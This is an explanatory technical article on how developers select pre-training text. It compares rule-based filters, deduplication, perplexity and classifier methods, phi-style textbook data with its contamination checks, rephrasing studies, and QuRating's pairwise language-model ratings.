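# Choosing pre-training text with language-model judgments: QuRating, FineWeb-Edu, textbook-style data and multi-criterion ratings compared

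## How pre-training text is selected, and why language models were asked to judge it

Pre-training data selection means choosing which part of a much larger body of text to train a language model on. Since 2023, many developers have used another language model to help make this choice by judging web pages against a written description of good training text.

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pre-training, the first stage of building the model, developers run it over trillions of tokens of ordinary writing and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions, but they are small by comparison. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen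 Institute for AI, building the base model took over 90% of the project's computation. Developers therefore have good reason to select text that produces an equally capable model from fewer tokens.

### The crawl, and what developers throw away

Most open projects get their web text from Common Crawl, an organisation that has published snapshots of the public web since 2007. Its October 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion pages. The snapshots overlap, so anyone who combines dozens of them collects many pages several times. Only 0.7 billion of the 2.14 billion pages in the August 2026 snapshot were at addresses new to the crawler, according to Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026) in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*. The crawl is also not a random sample of the web, as it favours wikis, news sites and blogs and leans heavily towards English (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Reflections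 and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*).

Developers select training text from a pool that contains only a small part of the raw crawl. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) reported how much text remained after each stage of filtering. After a blocklist of fraudulent and adult sites, text extraction and a language check, 48% of documents remained. Rules against spam and repetition reduced that to 23%, and deduplication reduced it to just over a tenth. *Olmo 3* started with 252.6 billion documents and had 38.8 billion left after applying its rules and 9.7 billion, under 4% of the original number, after removing duplicates.

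These figures make the web look worse than it is, because a developer building an English model discards every page in Hindi or Polish, however good. In *FLUX* (2026), which gives counts for part of a 2025 snapshot, language identification removed 81% of all tokens, and a widely used set of quality rules removed 1.4%. Much of the other discarded text is boilerplate. *Dolma* (2024) reports that deduplication removed about 70% of paragraphs, mostly headers and navigation menus. Trillions of tokens of uneven quality still remain, and choosing among them is harder.

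### The older tools

The simplest way to select text is with rules about its surface form. C4, an early web dataset from Google, drops lines that lack closing punctuation and whole pages that contain a curly bracket, which is usually a sign of program code. Later developers tuned such rules by experiment. For FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token dataset from the company Hugging Face, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024) compared a better and a worse set of pages on more than 50 statistics. They looked for values at which the worse set was over-represented, which gave them 16 cut-offs, and tested these by training small models. They kept three, including one that removes any page on which at most 12% of lines end in punctuation. Together the three removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

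Rules like these catch broken pages, but they can't distinguish a careful explanation of photosynthesis from a well-punctuated advertisement for houseplants. The blunter rules also remove useful text. RefinedWeb found that word blocklists can easily exclude medical and legal pages.

Deduplication removes exact copies, which are easy to find, and near-copies, which many pipelines detect with MinHash. MinHash reduces each page's set of short word sequences to a list of hash values. The probability that any one value matches between two pages equals their overlap *s*, the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. FineWeb uses five-word sequences and computes 112 values per page, in 14 groups of eight. It treats two pages as duplicates if all eight values match in at least one group, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, or about 77% at an overlap of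 0.75 and 5% at 0.5.

Whether a page has copies is a poor guide to its quality. Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated all 96 of FineWeb's snapshots against one another, which barely helped. When they examined one old snapshot, a model trained on the 31 billion tokens that remained did worse than one trained on 171 billion tokens drawn from the removed text, because the remaining text contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. They then deduplicated each snapshot separately instead, which reduced the pool from 36 trillion tokens to 20 trillion, and further rules reduced it to 15 trillion. Deduplication also can't select the best tenth of a pool, because it only removes copies.

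Perplexity filtering scores each page by how well a small language model predicts it. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over the page's tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gives a token based on the tokens before it, and the perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) trained their scoring model on Wikipedia and split the pages of each language into three equal parts by perplexity. Word representations they trained on the lowest-perplexity third of the English pages, which most resembled Wikipedia, scored 77.9 on an analogy test, compared with 62.0 for the highest-perplexity third.

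So the signal is real, but it measures similarity to Wikipedia. The third least like Wikipedia also contained valid text with different vocabulary, such as chatty blog comments and jargon-heavy specialist forums, and Wenzek and colleagues decided not to delete anything based on this score. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *QuRating* that simple, repetitive text also passes a perplexity filter because it is easy to predict. That may be why *When Less is More* (2023) got its best results by keeping the middle of the perplexity range. A model trained on the middle half had about 1% better perplexity than one trained on everything.

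A reference-based classifier is trained to distinguish chosen example texts from ordinary pages, and the developer keeps the pages that most resemble the examples. OpenAI filtered Common Crawl this way for GPT-3, using as examples Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Filtering and removing near-copies reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Wettig and colleagues object that a whole domain such as Wikipedia is an imprecise stand-in for quality. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and ran it on American high-school newspapers. It gave higher scores to those from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not correspond to the factual reliability of news sources or to literary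 prizes.

Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, saw a statistical defect in the same filter. A classifier picks the pages most typical of the references, and nothing guarantees that the selection as a whole has the references' variety. Their alternative, DSIR, aims to match the whole distribution:

1. Turn each page into counts over 10,000 buckets, with a hash function assigning every word and every pair of adjacent words to a bucket.
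2. Estimate, by counting, how common each bucket is in the target texts and in the pool.
3. Give a page with counts *z* the weight *w* = *p*(*z*)/*q*(*z*), where *p* is its probability under the target's frequencies and *q* its probability under the pool's. Then draw pages without replacement, with chances proportional to *w*.

DSIR takes little compute. One machine with 96 processor cores selected 100 million documents in 4.5 hours. With Wikipedia and books as the target, DSIR beat both random selection and the GPT-3-style classifier by 2 to 2.5% on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. But somebody still has to pick the target, and when Xie and colleagues selected text for one specialised task and tested on another, the worst choice of target lowered performance by 6% on average. The score also adds up one log-ratio for every word and word pair, and since these are negative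 on average, a longer page tends to score lower. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) finds that the published method favours short documents for this reason.

### Annotate, train a rater, select

Rules count characters, deduplication finds copies, and the statistical methods mostly measure likeness to some chosen text. A developer who wants, say, clear step-by-step explanations can't select for them with any of these tools without first finding a collection of such explanations. With a large language model, the developer can describe the wanted text in plain words. For phi-1, a small coding model from 2023, GPT-4 judged which code files would help a student to learn. QuRating used GPT-3.5 to judge which of two texts was better on each of four criteria, and FineWeb-Edu used Llama 3 to score web pages for educational value. Ziems and colleagues argue that the written definition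 is a weakness of this approach, because it is brittle and may leave out what particular users or tasks need.

These schemes share a pattern of three steps.

1. A large model, the annotator model, judges a sample of documents on a criterion, meaning one named property such as educational value. The sample is small. FineWeb-Edu's was 460,000 pages.
2. Developers train a much smaller model, the rater, to reproduce those judgments, and run it over the whole pool. Each document gets a number, its rating.
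3. A selection rule turns the ratings into a training set. It may keep everything above a fixed mark, or keep the highest-rated documents until they fill the token budget (top-k selection), or draw at random with better odds for higher ratings.

The rater is used to save compute. A model needs about 2 operations per parameter to process one token. An annotator with 70 billion parameters would therefore need 2 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 2.1 × 10²⁴, operations to process all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb. A rater built on a 110-million-parameter encoder (a model that turns a text into a list of numbers and doesn't generate text) needs 2 × 110 million × 15 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²¹, operations, which is about 640 times fewer.

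| Task | Tokens read | Parameters | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator reads the whole pool | 15 trillion | 70 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Rater reads the whole pool | 15 trillion | 110 million | 3.3 × 10²¹ |
| Annotator reads 460,000 pages of 1,000 tokens | 0.46 billion | 70 billion | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ |

Training a model takes roughly three times as many operations per token as using it to read, so having the annotator read the whole pool would take as much computation as training a new 70-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion tokens. The FineWeb-Edu rater used 6,000 hours of processing time on Nvidia's H100 AI chips. Multiplying by 640 gives nearly 4 million hours for the annotator to do the same job, whereas the 70-odd test models that Penedo and colleagues trained for FineWeb took an estimated 80,000 hours in total. The annotator's actual share of the computation is about 2% of the rater's,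 if a page runs to about 1,000 tokens.

The drawback of this saving is that a rater can repeat every mistake the annotator makes consistently. Developers usually wouldn't notice, because they check the rater by its agreement with the annotator on documents held back from training.

### How developers tell whether a selection worked

The usual test is to train the same model on two selections of equal size, one of which is often a uniform sample (documents chosen at random from the pool). Developers then compare the models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Five benchmarks recur in work on data selection.

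- MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects, from law to physics.
- ARC: multiple-choice science questions from school exams, in an easy and a harder set.
- HellaSwag: choosing the most sensible ending for a short description of events or a set of instructions.
- OpenBookQA: elementary science questions that require combining a textbook fact with everyday knowledge.
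- HumanEval: 164 short Python programming problems, with automatic tests that run the model's code.

MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA test the kind of knowledge that textbooks contain, while HellaSwag depends more on everyday common sense. A filter can therefore raise a model's score on one benchmark and lower it on another.

Data experiments mostly use models of one or two billion parameters, because a developer must train a new one for each selection. Models trained with little computation often do no better than guessing on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which makes it hard to compare selections. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues chose benchmarks on which small models already beat chance and scores varied little between random samples of the same data. They also trained two models per selection and averaged the scores. For its small models, *Olmo 3* instead measures bits per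 byte, which is how improbable the correct answer is under the model, divided by the answer's length. This measure can change even while the model still picks wrong options.

Validation loss is the average loss on text kept out of training, and validation perplexity is the same quantity on an exponential scale. Both measure how well a model predicts new text, so both depend on which text is held out. A model trained on encyclopaedia pages will predict other encyclopaedia pages well and forum posts poorly. Better perplexity also does not always mean better benchmark results. In the experiments of Wettig and colleagues, selecting text for its writing style gave the best perplexity but little improvement on benchmarks.

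### Four questions for any scheme

- What is judged? One broad property and several narrow ones can lead to very different training sets, even when the developers call all of them quality.
- How is it asked? Scoring a single page from 0 to 5 and choosing the better of two pages are different tasks, and a model may be more dependable at one of them.
- How do ratings become a selection? A strict cut-off and a weighted draw give different training sets from identical ratings.
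- What is the result compared with? Xie and colleagues found the GPT-3-style classifier about as good as random selection from the Pile, a popular mixed dataset. They suspected that the comparison was at fault, since the makers of the Pile had already filtered it with a classifier of the same kind.

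## Textbook-style data: filtering for teaching value and writing new text

phi-1 is a language model with 1.3 billion parameters that writes short Python functions. Microsoft Research released it in June 2023, when most of the open models with similar scores were about ten times larger and had trained on far more data.

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, looked through random samples from The Stack, a large collection of openly licensed source code. Many files made no sense without other files, many only set constants or laid out buttons, and the interesting algorithms were often buried in badly documented functions. They guessed that a model would learn faster from text that was, like a good textbook, "clear, self-contained, instructive, and balanced". To get such text, they filtered existing code and had another model write new material. The published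 scores mix the effects of the two, so separating out the filter's contribution takes some work.

### Building the training set

1. The pool was the Python part of The Stack plus code from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. It held 35 million files and samples, or 35 billion tokens.
2. GPT-4, the annotator model, judged about 100,000 of these (0.3%) on one criterion: "educational value for a student whose goal is to learn basic coding concepts".
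3. Gunasekar and colleagues trained a rater on those judgments. An older code model, CodeGen, turned each file into a list of numbers, and a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) predicted GPT-4's judgment from the list.
4. They ran the rater over the pool and kept about 6 billion tokens, roughly a sixth.
5. GPT-3.5 wrote just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks, in which prose alternates with code.
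6. GPT-3.5 also wrote about 880,000 exercises, or 180 million tokens. Each one gives a function's name and a description of what the function should do, followed by a solution.

*Textbooks Are All You Need* shows a highly rated file with short functions that compute distances between vectors. Its example of a poorly rated file is part of a text-editor plug-in that sets a dozen variables to their starting values.

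Unlike the filter, the writing steps had a problem with repetition, because a model given the same prompt many times returns much the same textbook each time. Gunasekar and colleagues therefore varied the topic and intended reader of each textbook, and the function name in each exercise. They withheld some details of the generation process for commercial reasons.

They pre-trained the model on the filtered code and the textbooks for about eight passes, a total of 50 billion tokens, which took under four days on eight chips. They then fine-tuned it on the exercises for seven hours. Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialised dataset.

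### What each ingredient added

The finished model solved 50.6% of HumanEval's problems and 55.5% of those in MBPP, another set of basic Python problems. StarCoder, with 15.5 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, scored 33.6% and 52.7%. HumanEval scores for the intermediate stages show what produced phi-1's result.

| Parameters | Training data | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | Unfiltered code | 12.19% |
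| 350 million | Filtered code | 17.68% |
| 350 million | Filtered code and textbooks | 20.12% |
| 350 million | Filtered code and textbooks, then exercises | 45% |
| 1.3 billion | Filtered code and textbooks | 29% |
| 1.3 billion | Filtered code and textbooks, then exercises | 50.6% |

The first two rows are the cleanest test of the filter, which raised the number of solved problems from 20 to 29. Training on filtered code also took less than half as many steps, 36,000 compared with 96,000, and the score on unfiltered code had levelled off by 96,000 steps. Adding the textbooks solved four more problems. A score near 20% on 164 problems has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the gain from the textbooks could easily be chance, and even the gain from the filter is not certain.

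The exercises made up less than 3% of the tokens and raised the small model's score by 25 points and the large model's by 22. phi-1's headline result therefore mostly reflects fine-tuning on synthetic exercises and is weak evidence for filtering, although people often cite it to support filtering.

Gunasekar and colleagues also found that fine-tuning helped with tasks the exercises didn't cover, such as writing small games with the Pygame library. They suggest the exercises helped the model organise what it had learned in pre-training. Their evidence is a handful of examples, which they compared by eye.

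### Had phi-1 seen the test?

In HumanEval, the model is given a function's name and description and has to write the code. The exercises have the same form. GPT-3.5 may have been trained on HumanEval, which had been public since 2021, so it could have written near-copies of the test problems without anyone asking it to. Gunasekar and colleagues checked for this contamination in three ways.

First, they searched the exercises for any run of 13 words that also occurs in a HumanEval description. They found four matches, all coincidental. This check is weak because it misses reworded problems. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) shows that training on reworded HumanEval problems raised the score of a 13-billion-parameter version of CodeLlama from 36.0% to 81.1%.

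The second check was stricter. They measured how similar each exercise was to each HumanEval problem in meaning and in the structure of the code, removed the close matches and trained phi-1 again. After they removed 354,000 exercises, 40% of the total, the score fell from 50.6% to 45.1%, still above the 41.5% that StarCoder reached with a helpful prompt. Under the narrowest definition of a close match, which removed 42,500 exercises, the results split like this:

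| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 without the close matches | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 with a close match among the exercises | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| 93 without one | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |

phi-1's whole lead over StarCoder comes from problems that resemble an exercise. This isn't proof of leakage. StarCoder also does twice as well on those problems, so they are probably common, easy types that any set of exercises would include, and the retrained model keeps most of its advantage on them. But it does suggest that the exercises mainly taught phi-1 the kind of problem that HumanEval contains.

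For the third check, a separate team that had not seen the exercises wrote 50 unusual problems, and GPT-4 graded the answers. phi-1 scored 52% and StarCoder 51%, although StarCoder had been 17 points behind on HumanEval. Gunasekar and colleagues write that the new problems rank the models in the same order as HumanEval, but their figures contradict this. The 350-million-parameter version of phi-1 beat StarCoder on HumanEval, 45% to 34%, but lost to it on the new problems, 45% to 51%. GPT-4 gave marks for partly correct answers, which HumanEval does not, so the size of the gap is hard to compare between the two tests.

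### From phi-1.5 to phi-4

phi-1.5 applied the same approach to general knowledge and common sense. Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, chose 20,000 topics and generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text about them, with samples of web pages in the prompts for variety. They added phi-1's 7 billion tokens, so the only text by people was 6 billion tokens of filtered code.

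They also trained two comparison models of the same size. Phi-1.5-web-only was trained on web pages and code filtered with phi-1's method, with no synthetic text, while phi-1.5-web was trained on a mixture of filtered data and synthetic text. Falcon-RW, a model of similar size trained on all of RefinedWeb, provides a rough baseline for the same kind of web text without the teaching-value filter.

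| Benchmark | Falcon-RW | phi-1.5-web-only | phi-1.5 | phi-1.5-web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, harder set | 28.2% | 32.9% | 44.4% | 44.9% |
| MMLU | 25.9% | 30.9% | 37.6% | 37.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 24.4% | 27.4% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| HellaSwag | 46.6% | 47.8% | 47.6% | 48.4% |

Filtering kept about 15% of RefinedWeb and was associated with gains of 3 to 5 points on benchmarks that test school knowledge. Synthetic text was associated with a further gain of 7 to 12 points. Neither made much difference on HellaSwag. The comparison is less controlled than phi-1's because a different laboratory trained Falcon-RW with a different set-up, and phi-1.5-web was trained on twice as many tokens as phi-1.5.

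Doubts about contamination continued with phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter successor. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compares models' scores on GSM8K, a popular set of arithmetic word problems, with their scores on new problems of matching difficulty. phi-2 scored 56.9% on GSM8K and 49.5% on the new problems, and Phi is one of two model families that the paper names as overfit to GSM8K. Google's Gemma 7B dropped slightly more, so a drop of this size can occur without textbook-style training.

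By 2024 Microsoft was again training on large amounts of web text. phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens in two phases. The first used mostly web pages that Microsoft had filtered by "educational level", and the second combined a more strictly filtered subset with synthetic text. According to *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft deliberately filtered out facts such as the result of a particular Premier League match, to leave a small model more capacity for reasoning. The benchmark scores are consistent with that choice: phi-3-mini scored higher than Mistral 7B on MMLU (68.8% to 61.7%) but lower on TriviaQA, a quiz of general facts (64.0% to 75.2%). Mistral 7B is also nearly twice the size, which helps with storing facts.

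While developing phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (*Phi-4 Technical Report*, 2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model only on synthetic text. They compared it with phi-3-medium, which was trained on both synthetic and non-synthetic text. The synthetic-only model scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval and 4.9 higher on competition mathematics, but 14.8 lower on TriviaQA, and it invented facts more often. Replacing half of the synthetic text with rewritten web pages reduced the TriviaQA gap to 7.7 points.

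Abdin and colleagues' final mixture for phi-4's 10 trillion training tokens was 40% synthetic text, 15% rewritten web pages, 15% filtered web pages, 20% code, and 10% books, papers and similar sources. The synthetic part contained 50 types of dataset, and training went through it almost 14 times. The web filter was trained on about a million annotations by a language model, compared with 100,000 for phi-1. It favoured pages with scientific and technical keywords, so they built a separate process to find good pages about subjects such as history, travel and the arts.

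Phi-4's developers also dealt with contamination better, by testing the finished model on American school mathematics competitions held in November 2024, after they had collected all the training data. The model outscored others of its size and several much larger ones. This is good evidence that its mathematical ability is real, but the test can't separate the effect of the synthetic text from that of the later training stages.

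### What a generator can do that a filter can't

A filter can only keep text that already exists. If no page in the pool explains recursion well to a beginner, no cut-off will produce one. A filter also can't separate a page's content from its style, so keeping the rare facts on a page means keeping its terrible prose too.

Someone who generates text can use the prompt to set its topic, reader, level and format. Abdin and colleagues argue that generated text is also easier to learn from. A person may work out a mathematical proof on scrap paper and then put the answer first in the write-up, so a model trained on it has to predict the answer before seeing any reasoning. A language model writes from left to right, so each token follows from the ones before it.

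A drawback of generating text is that the generator's mistakes become training data. Unlike a filter, which can let in bad pages that already exist, a generator can add new false statements in confident textbook prose. Gunasekar and colleagues noticed a high error rate in GPT-3.5's output and thought GPT-4 would have done better. For phi-4, Abdin and colleagues ran generated code against tests and took majority votes over answers to questions. They also found that small errors in the source text could badly damage the documents a model wrote from it, so they still had to filter human text carefully.

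Rephrasing is a compromise between filtering and writing new text. A model rewrites a web page in another form, such as an encyclopaedia article or a list of questions and answers, so that the facts come from the page and only the style comes from the model. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, credits the approach to a 2024 method called WRAP, which made pre-training more than three times faster. Rephrasing requires less knowledge than writing a textbook, so a small, cheap model is enough. By 2025, rephrasing had become the more common approach in industry.

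Rewriting still introduces errors. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, include a sample in which a 7-billion-parameter model turned an advertisement for a Porsche part into questions and answers. In the advertisement, "bolts in stock location" means that the part attaches where the original did. The model misread "bolts" as a noun and wrote a question about where to install the bolts.

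### Textbooks against rephrased web text

Kang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, studied which kind of synthetic text works better and how much of it to use. They used Mistral 7B to produce three datasets from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. In two of them, the model rephrased the pages, as clean encyclopaedia-style prose in one and as questions and answers in the other. For the third, it used each page to plan a ten-chapter textbook on the same subject, then wrote each chapter from the plan alone, so the facts in the chapters came largely from the model's memory. One sample plan, for a textbook on the Baltimore Orioles' spring training, mistakenly lists the Gulf Coast League as one of the baseball team's two fields.

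They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of synthetic and ordinary text, and measured validation loss on 14 kinds of English text plus a set of Wikipedia articles. For models with 1 billion parameters, they described the effect of more data with the formula

L(D) = B / D^β + E

where L is the loss, D the number of training tokens, and B, β and E are constants fitted separately for each mixture. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. Curves fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion to within about 0.4%.

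| Synthetic text | At a 33% share | At a 67% share | Alone | Best share in a finer search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased as encyclopaedia prose | Better than the crawl | About the same as at 33% | No real gain over the crawl | About 30% |
| Rephrased as questions and answers | Better than the crawl | About the same as at 33% | No real gain over the crawl | 50% for small runs, falling towards 30% |
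| Textbooks | Better than the crawl after about 20 billion tokens | Worse than the crawl | Clearly worse than the crawl | Under 5% for small runs, rising with scale |

At the larger data budgets, models trained on a mixture with one-third rephrased text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than models trained on crawl text alone. Textbooks helped much less, and their advantage at a 33% share seemed to be smaller for larger models.

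This apparent evidence against the phi recipe comes from a different measure than Microsoft's. Microsoft reported benchmark scores, whereas Kang and colleagues measured loss on law reports, film subtitles and novels, which puts a model trained mostly on textbooks at a disadvantage. They also used a far weaker generator than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and they acknowledge that they should have tested benchmarks as well.

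Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores over 12 benchmarks. Filtered web text did better than Cosmopedia, the best-known open attempt at synthetic textbooks, which Hugging Face made in the style of the phi data and which also includes blog posts and stories. Cosmopedia scored 10.33, web pages with the highest ratings for educational value scored 11.82, and DCLM, another filtered web dataset, scored 13.77. Scores varied by less than 0.5 between runs with different random seeds, so these gaps are unlikely to be noise.

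Rephrasing did better, depending on the format. Niklaus and colleagues had a small model rewrite the highly rated web pages in various formats and trained on an equal mix of rewritten and original text. Mathematical word problems scored 15.31, tables with a question 14.83, lists of frequently asked questions 14.45 and step-by-step tutorials 14.30. An older prompt that turns a page into textbook-like passages scored 11.81, the same as leaving the pages unchanged. So a textbook's tone seems to add nothing by itself, while presenting the material as problems, questions and steps helps.

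Some of that gain may come from training on text that resembles the tests in format, as Niklaus and colleagues warn. The table format raised the score on one reading-comprehension benchmark by almost 19 points, while all the new formats did slightly worse than DCLM on HellaSwag. For all four formats, training on rewritten text alone was worse than mixing it with web pages.

Rephrasing can also make pages that a filter would discard useful for training. Niklaus and colleagues rewrote the pages with the lowest educational ratings as tutorials and mixed them half and half with highly rated pages. The average score was 12.99, compared with 11.82 for highly rated pages alone. Rewriting the highly rated pages gave a still higher average of 14.30.

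Cosmopedia did better in the *BeyondWeb* tests. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on half Cosmopedia and half good web text averaged 47.1% on 14 benchmarks, compared with 45.5% for a model trained on the same web text twice. This difference from the results of Niklaus and colleagues probably arose mostly because they tested Cosmopedia without web text to make up for its narrow range. But when DatologyAI replaced the textbooks with plain summaries of the web pages, the average was 46.7%. If a one-line request for a summary works nearly as well, most of the benefit of this textbook data came from packing information into fewer words. DatologyAI sells data curation and was promoting its own method, which scored higher, but that gives it no obvious reason to overstate the results for plain summaries.

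### Organising text into whole books

None of these experiments tested whether it matters that a textbook is a book, with chapters that build on one another. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rephrasing*, did. At the Chinese company Tencent, they built a pipeline that covers more than 15,000 academic disciplines:

1. For each discipline, a language model writes 10 to 15 statements about it, and a search finds matching passages in a pre-training corpus.
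2. A clustering algorithm sorts the passages into 40 groups by subject.
3. A model plans a table of contents from the groups, in 16 versions for different readers and styles. Another check by a model rejects about 8% of the plans.
4. A model writes each section with ten source passages in front of it, and the sections together form a book.

The result was 686,000 books with a median length of about 44,000 tokens. Tao and colleagues then used mid-training, a shorter stage that follows the main pre-training, to train five copies of a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of which are active for any one token. Each copy was trained on 200 billion tokens, and only the 8% that came from books differed between copies.

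| Book portion of the data | Average over 28 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Whole synthetic books | 55.90 |
| The same text, each section as a separate document | 54.88 |
| Sections from different books joined at random | 54.89 |
| Source documents rephrased one by one | 54.73 |
| The original, human-written books | 54.81 |

The second row is the most interesting comparison because the words are identical. When each section is a separate document, the model can't look back at earlier sections while predicting its tokens, and that alone lowered the score by a full point. Joining unrelated sections into equally long documents didn't recover the point, so length doesn't explain the drop. Rephrasing did no better than the human-written books. This is less surprising than the previous experiments might suggest, since here rephrasing was compared with books instead of web pages.

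A rater that scores pages one at a time can't detect this kind of quality, because it depends on what comes before and after a page. The effect is small and was measured with only one training run per condition. Gains on two benchmarks, GSM8K and a stricter version of HumanEval, make up about 40% of the advantage over separate sections. Tao and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Llama 3 8B, and whole books again had the highest average score, at 40.96, followed by randomly joined sections at 40.10 and human-written books at 39.45.

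## QuRating: comparing pairs of texts on four criteria

In QuRating (February 2024), Wettig and colleagues at Princeton University had a language model compare pairs of texts on four criteria. GPT-4 had judged each text on its own for phi-1. Wettig and colleagues generated no training text, so their results, unlike phi-1's, show the effect of selection alone.

### The four questions

QuRating selected four criteria after trying several candidates. The criteria were meant to apply to many kinds of text and to depend on understanding the content, since a simple rule can handle surface features. They were also meant to separate texts finely, with few ties, and to complement each other rather than measure the same thing. GPT-3.5 made the judgments because GPT-4 was too expensive to use for so many.

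| Criterion | GPT-3.5 had to choose the text that | Clearly high | Clearly low | Agreement with the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | has the more polished and beautiful style | Novels, famous speeches | Spam, restaurant reviews | 97.6% |
| Facts and trivia | has more facts, with obscure ones preferred to common knowledge | Lists of fun facts, film trivia | Poems, textbook explanations | 91.9% |
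| Educational value | has more to teach, for example through clear explanations or step-by-step reasoning | Khan Academy lessons, science textbooks | Reality TV transcripts, gossip news | 98.2% |
| Required expertise | takes more prior knowledge to understand | Technical papers, patents | Children's books, nursery rhymes | 98.5% |

The criteria sometimes conflict. A textbook explanation rates high on educational value and low on facts and trivia, while an article about an obscure subject may do the reverse. A difficult text is not better than an easy one, so required expertise isn't really a measure of quality. Wettig and colleagues included it to find out how the difficulty of the training text affects a model.

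The last column comes from a check of the prompts. For each criterion, QuRating picked 40 documents that were clearly high and 40 that were clearly low, and had GPT-3.5 compare every high document with every low one. These comparisons were easy, such as a physics lesson against a reality show. The high agreement means that GPT-3.5 interpreted the questions as intended, but close calls are harder. Some texts rated high for educational value were about schools and universities but didn't teach anything.

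### Are comparisons more reliable than grades?

To test finer judgments, Wettig and colleagues ranked ten texts by writing style. The opening of an F. Scott Fitzgerald novel came first, a film review fifth, a child's story eighth and a string of random characters last. GPT-3.5 then judged the texts in two ways, by grading each from 1 to 10 and by comparing all 45 possible pairs. The comparisons matched the human ranking more closely (Kendall's tau of 0.79) than the grades did (0.61).

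Kendall's tau is the difference between the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order and the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, 0.79 means that GPT-3.5 ordered about 40 of the 45 pairs as the researchers did, and 0.61 means about 36. The initial evidence for comparisons was therefore a difference of roughly four pairs, on one criterion, with one model that is now several generations old. Wettig and colleagues warn that the difference will vary with the model and the prompt.

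Tests with newer models mostly favor comparisons over single scores too, although many of them use chatbot answers instead of web pages. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers. When scoring answers from 0 to 100, GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 59.8% of the pairs tied. Where the scores differed, they agreed with the reference labels 75.2% of the time. Direct comparison produced ties in only 3.9% of pairs and agreed with the reference labels 81.1% of the time. Where the scores had tied but the reference labels favored one answer, direct comparison chose correctly 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could often distinguish answers that it had scored the same. In *MENLO* (2025), which covers answer quality in 47 languages, comparisons also beat single scores across several models.

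Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to data selection in *MuRating*, ByteDance's multilingual successor to QuRating. They translated 200 pairs of English texts into Arabic and another 200 into Spanish, then had GPT-4o judge the originals and the translations. The judgments should have matched because the content was the same. Grades from 1 to 10 shifted considerably with the language, especially for texts of middling quality, while comparisons hardly changed. This shows that comparisons are more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate.

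Comparing texts in pairs can make a judge more easily swayed by style than scoring them separately does. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, rewrote the losing answer from a pair to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. This reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers directly, but in only 9% when it scored them separately. When both answers followed their instructions equally well, judges declared a tie in at most 7.3% of comparisons, whereas separate scores were equal in at least 84.6% of cases. A judge that has to pick a winner seems to rely on style when the texts otherwise differ little. On a criterion like educational value, it could mistake a confident tone for a clear explanation.

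Partly for this reason, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose single grades for *DataMan*, a later rating scheme with 14 criteria. They looked at the three documents that QuRating put highest for writing style and could barely tell them apart. They also objected to the cost, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of documents if every document is compared with every other. QuRating, however, compares each sampled text with only one other, and the rater then scores the remaining texts. Its judgments cost $2,820 for about 246,000 pairs on four criteria, compared with $13,858 for DataMan's 35,700 documents. Comparisons were evidently affordable, although most of that difference must come from DataMan's use of GPT-4.

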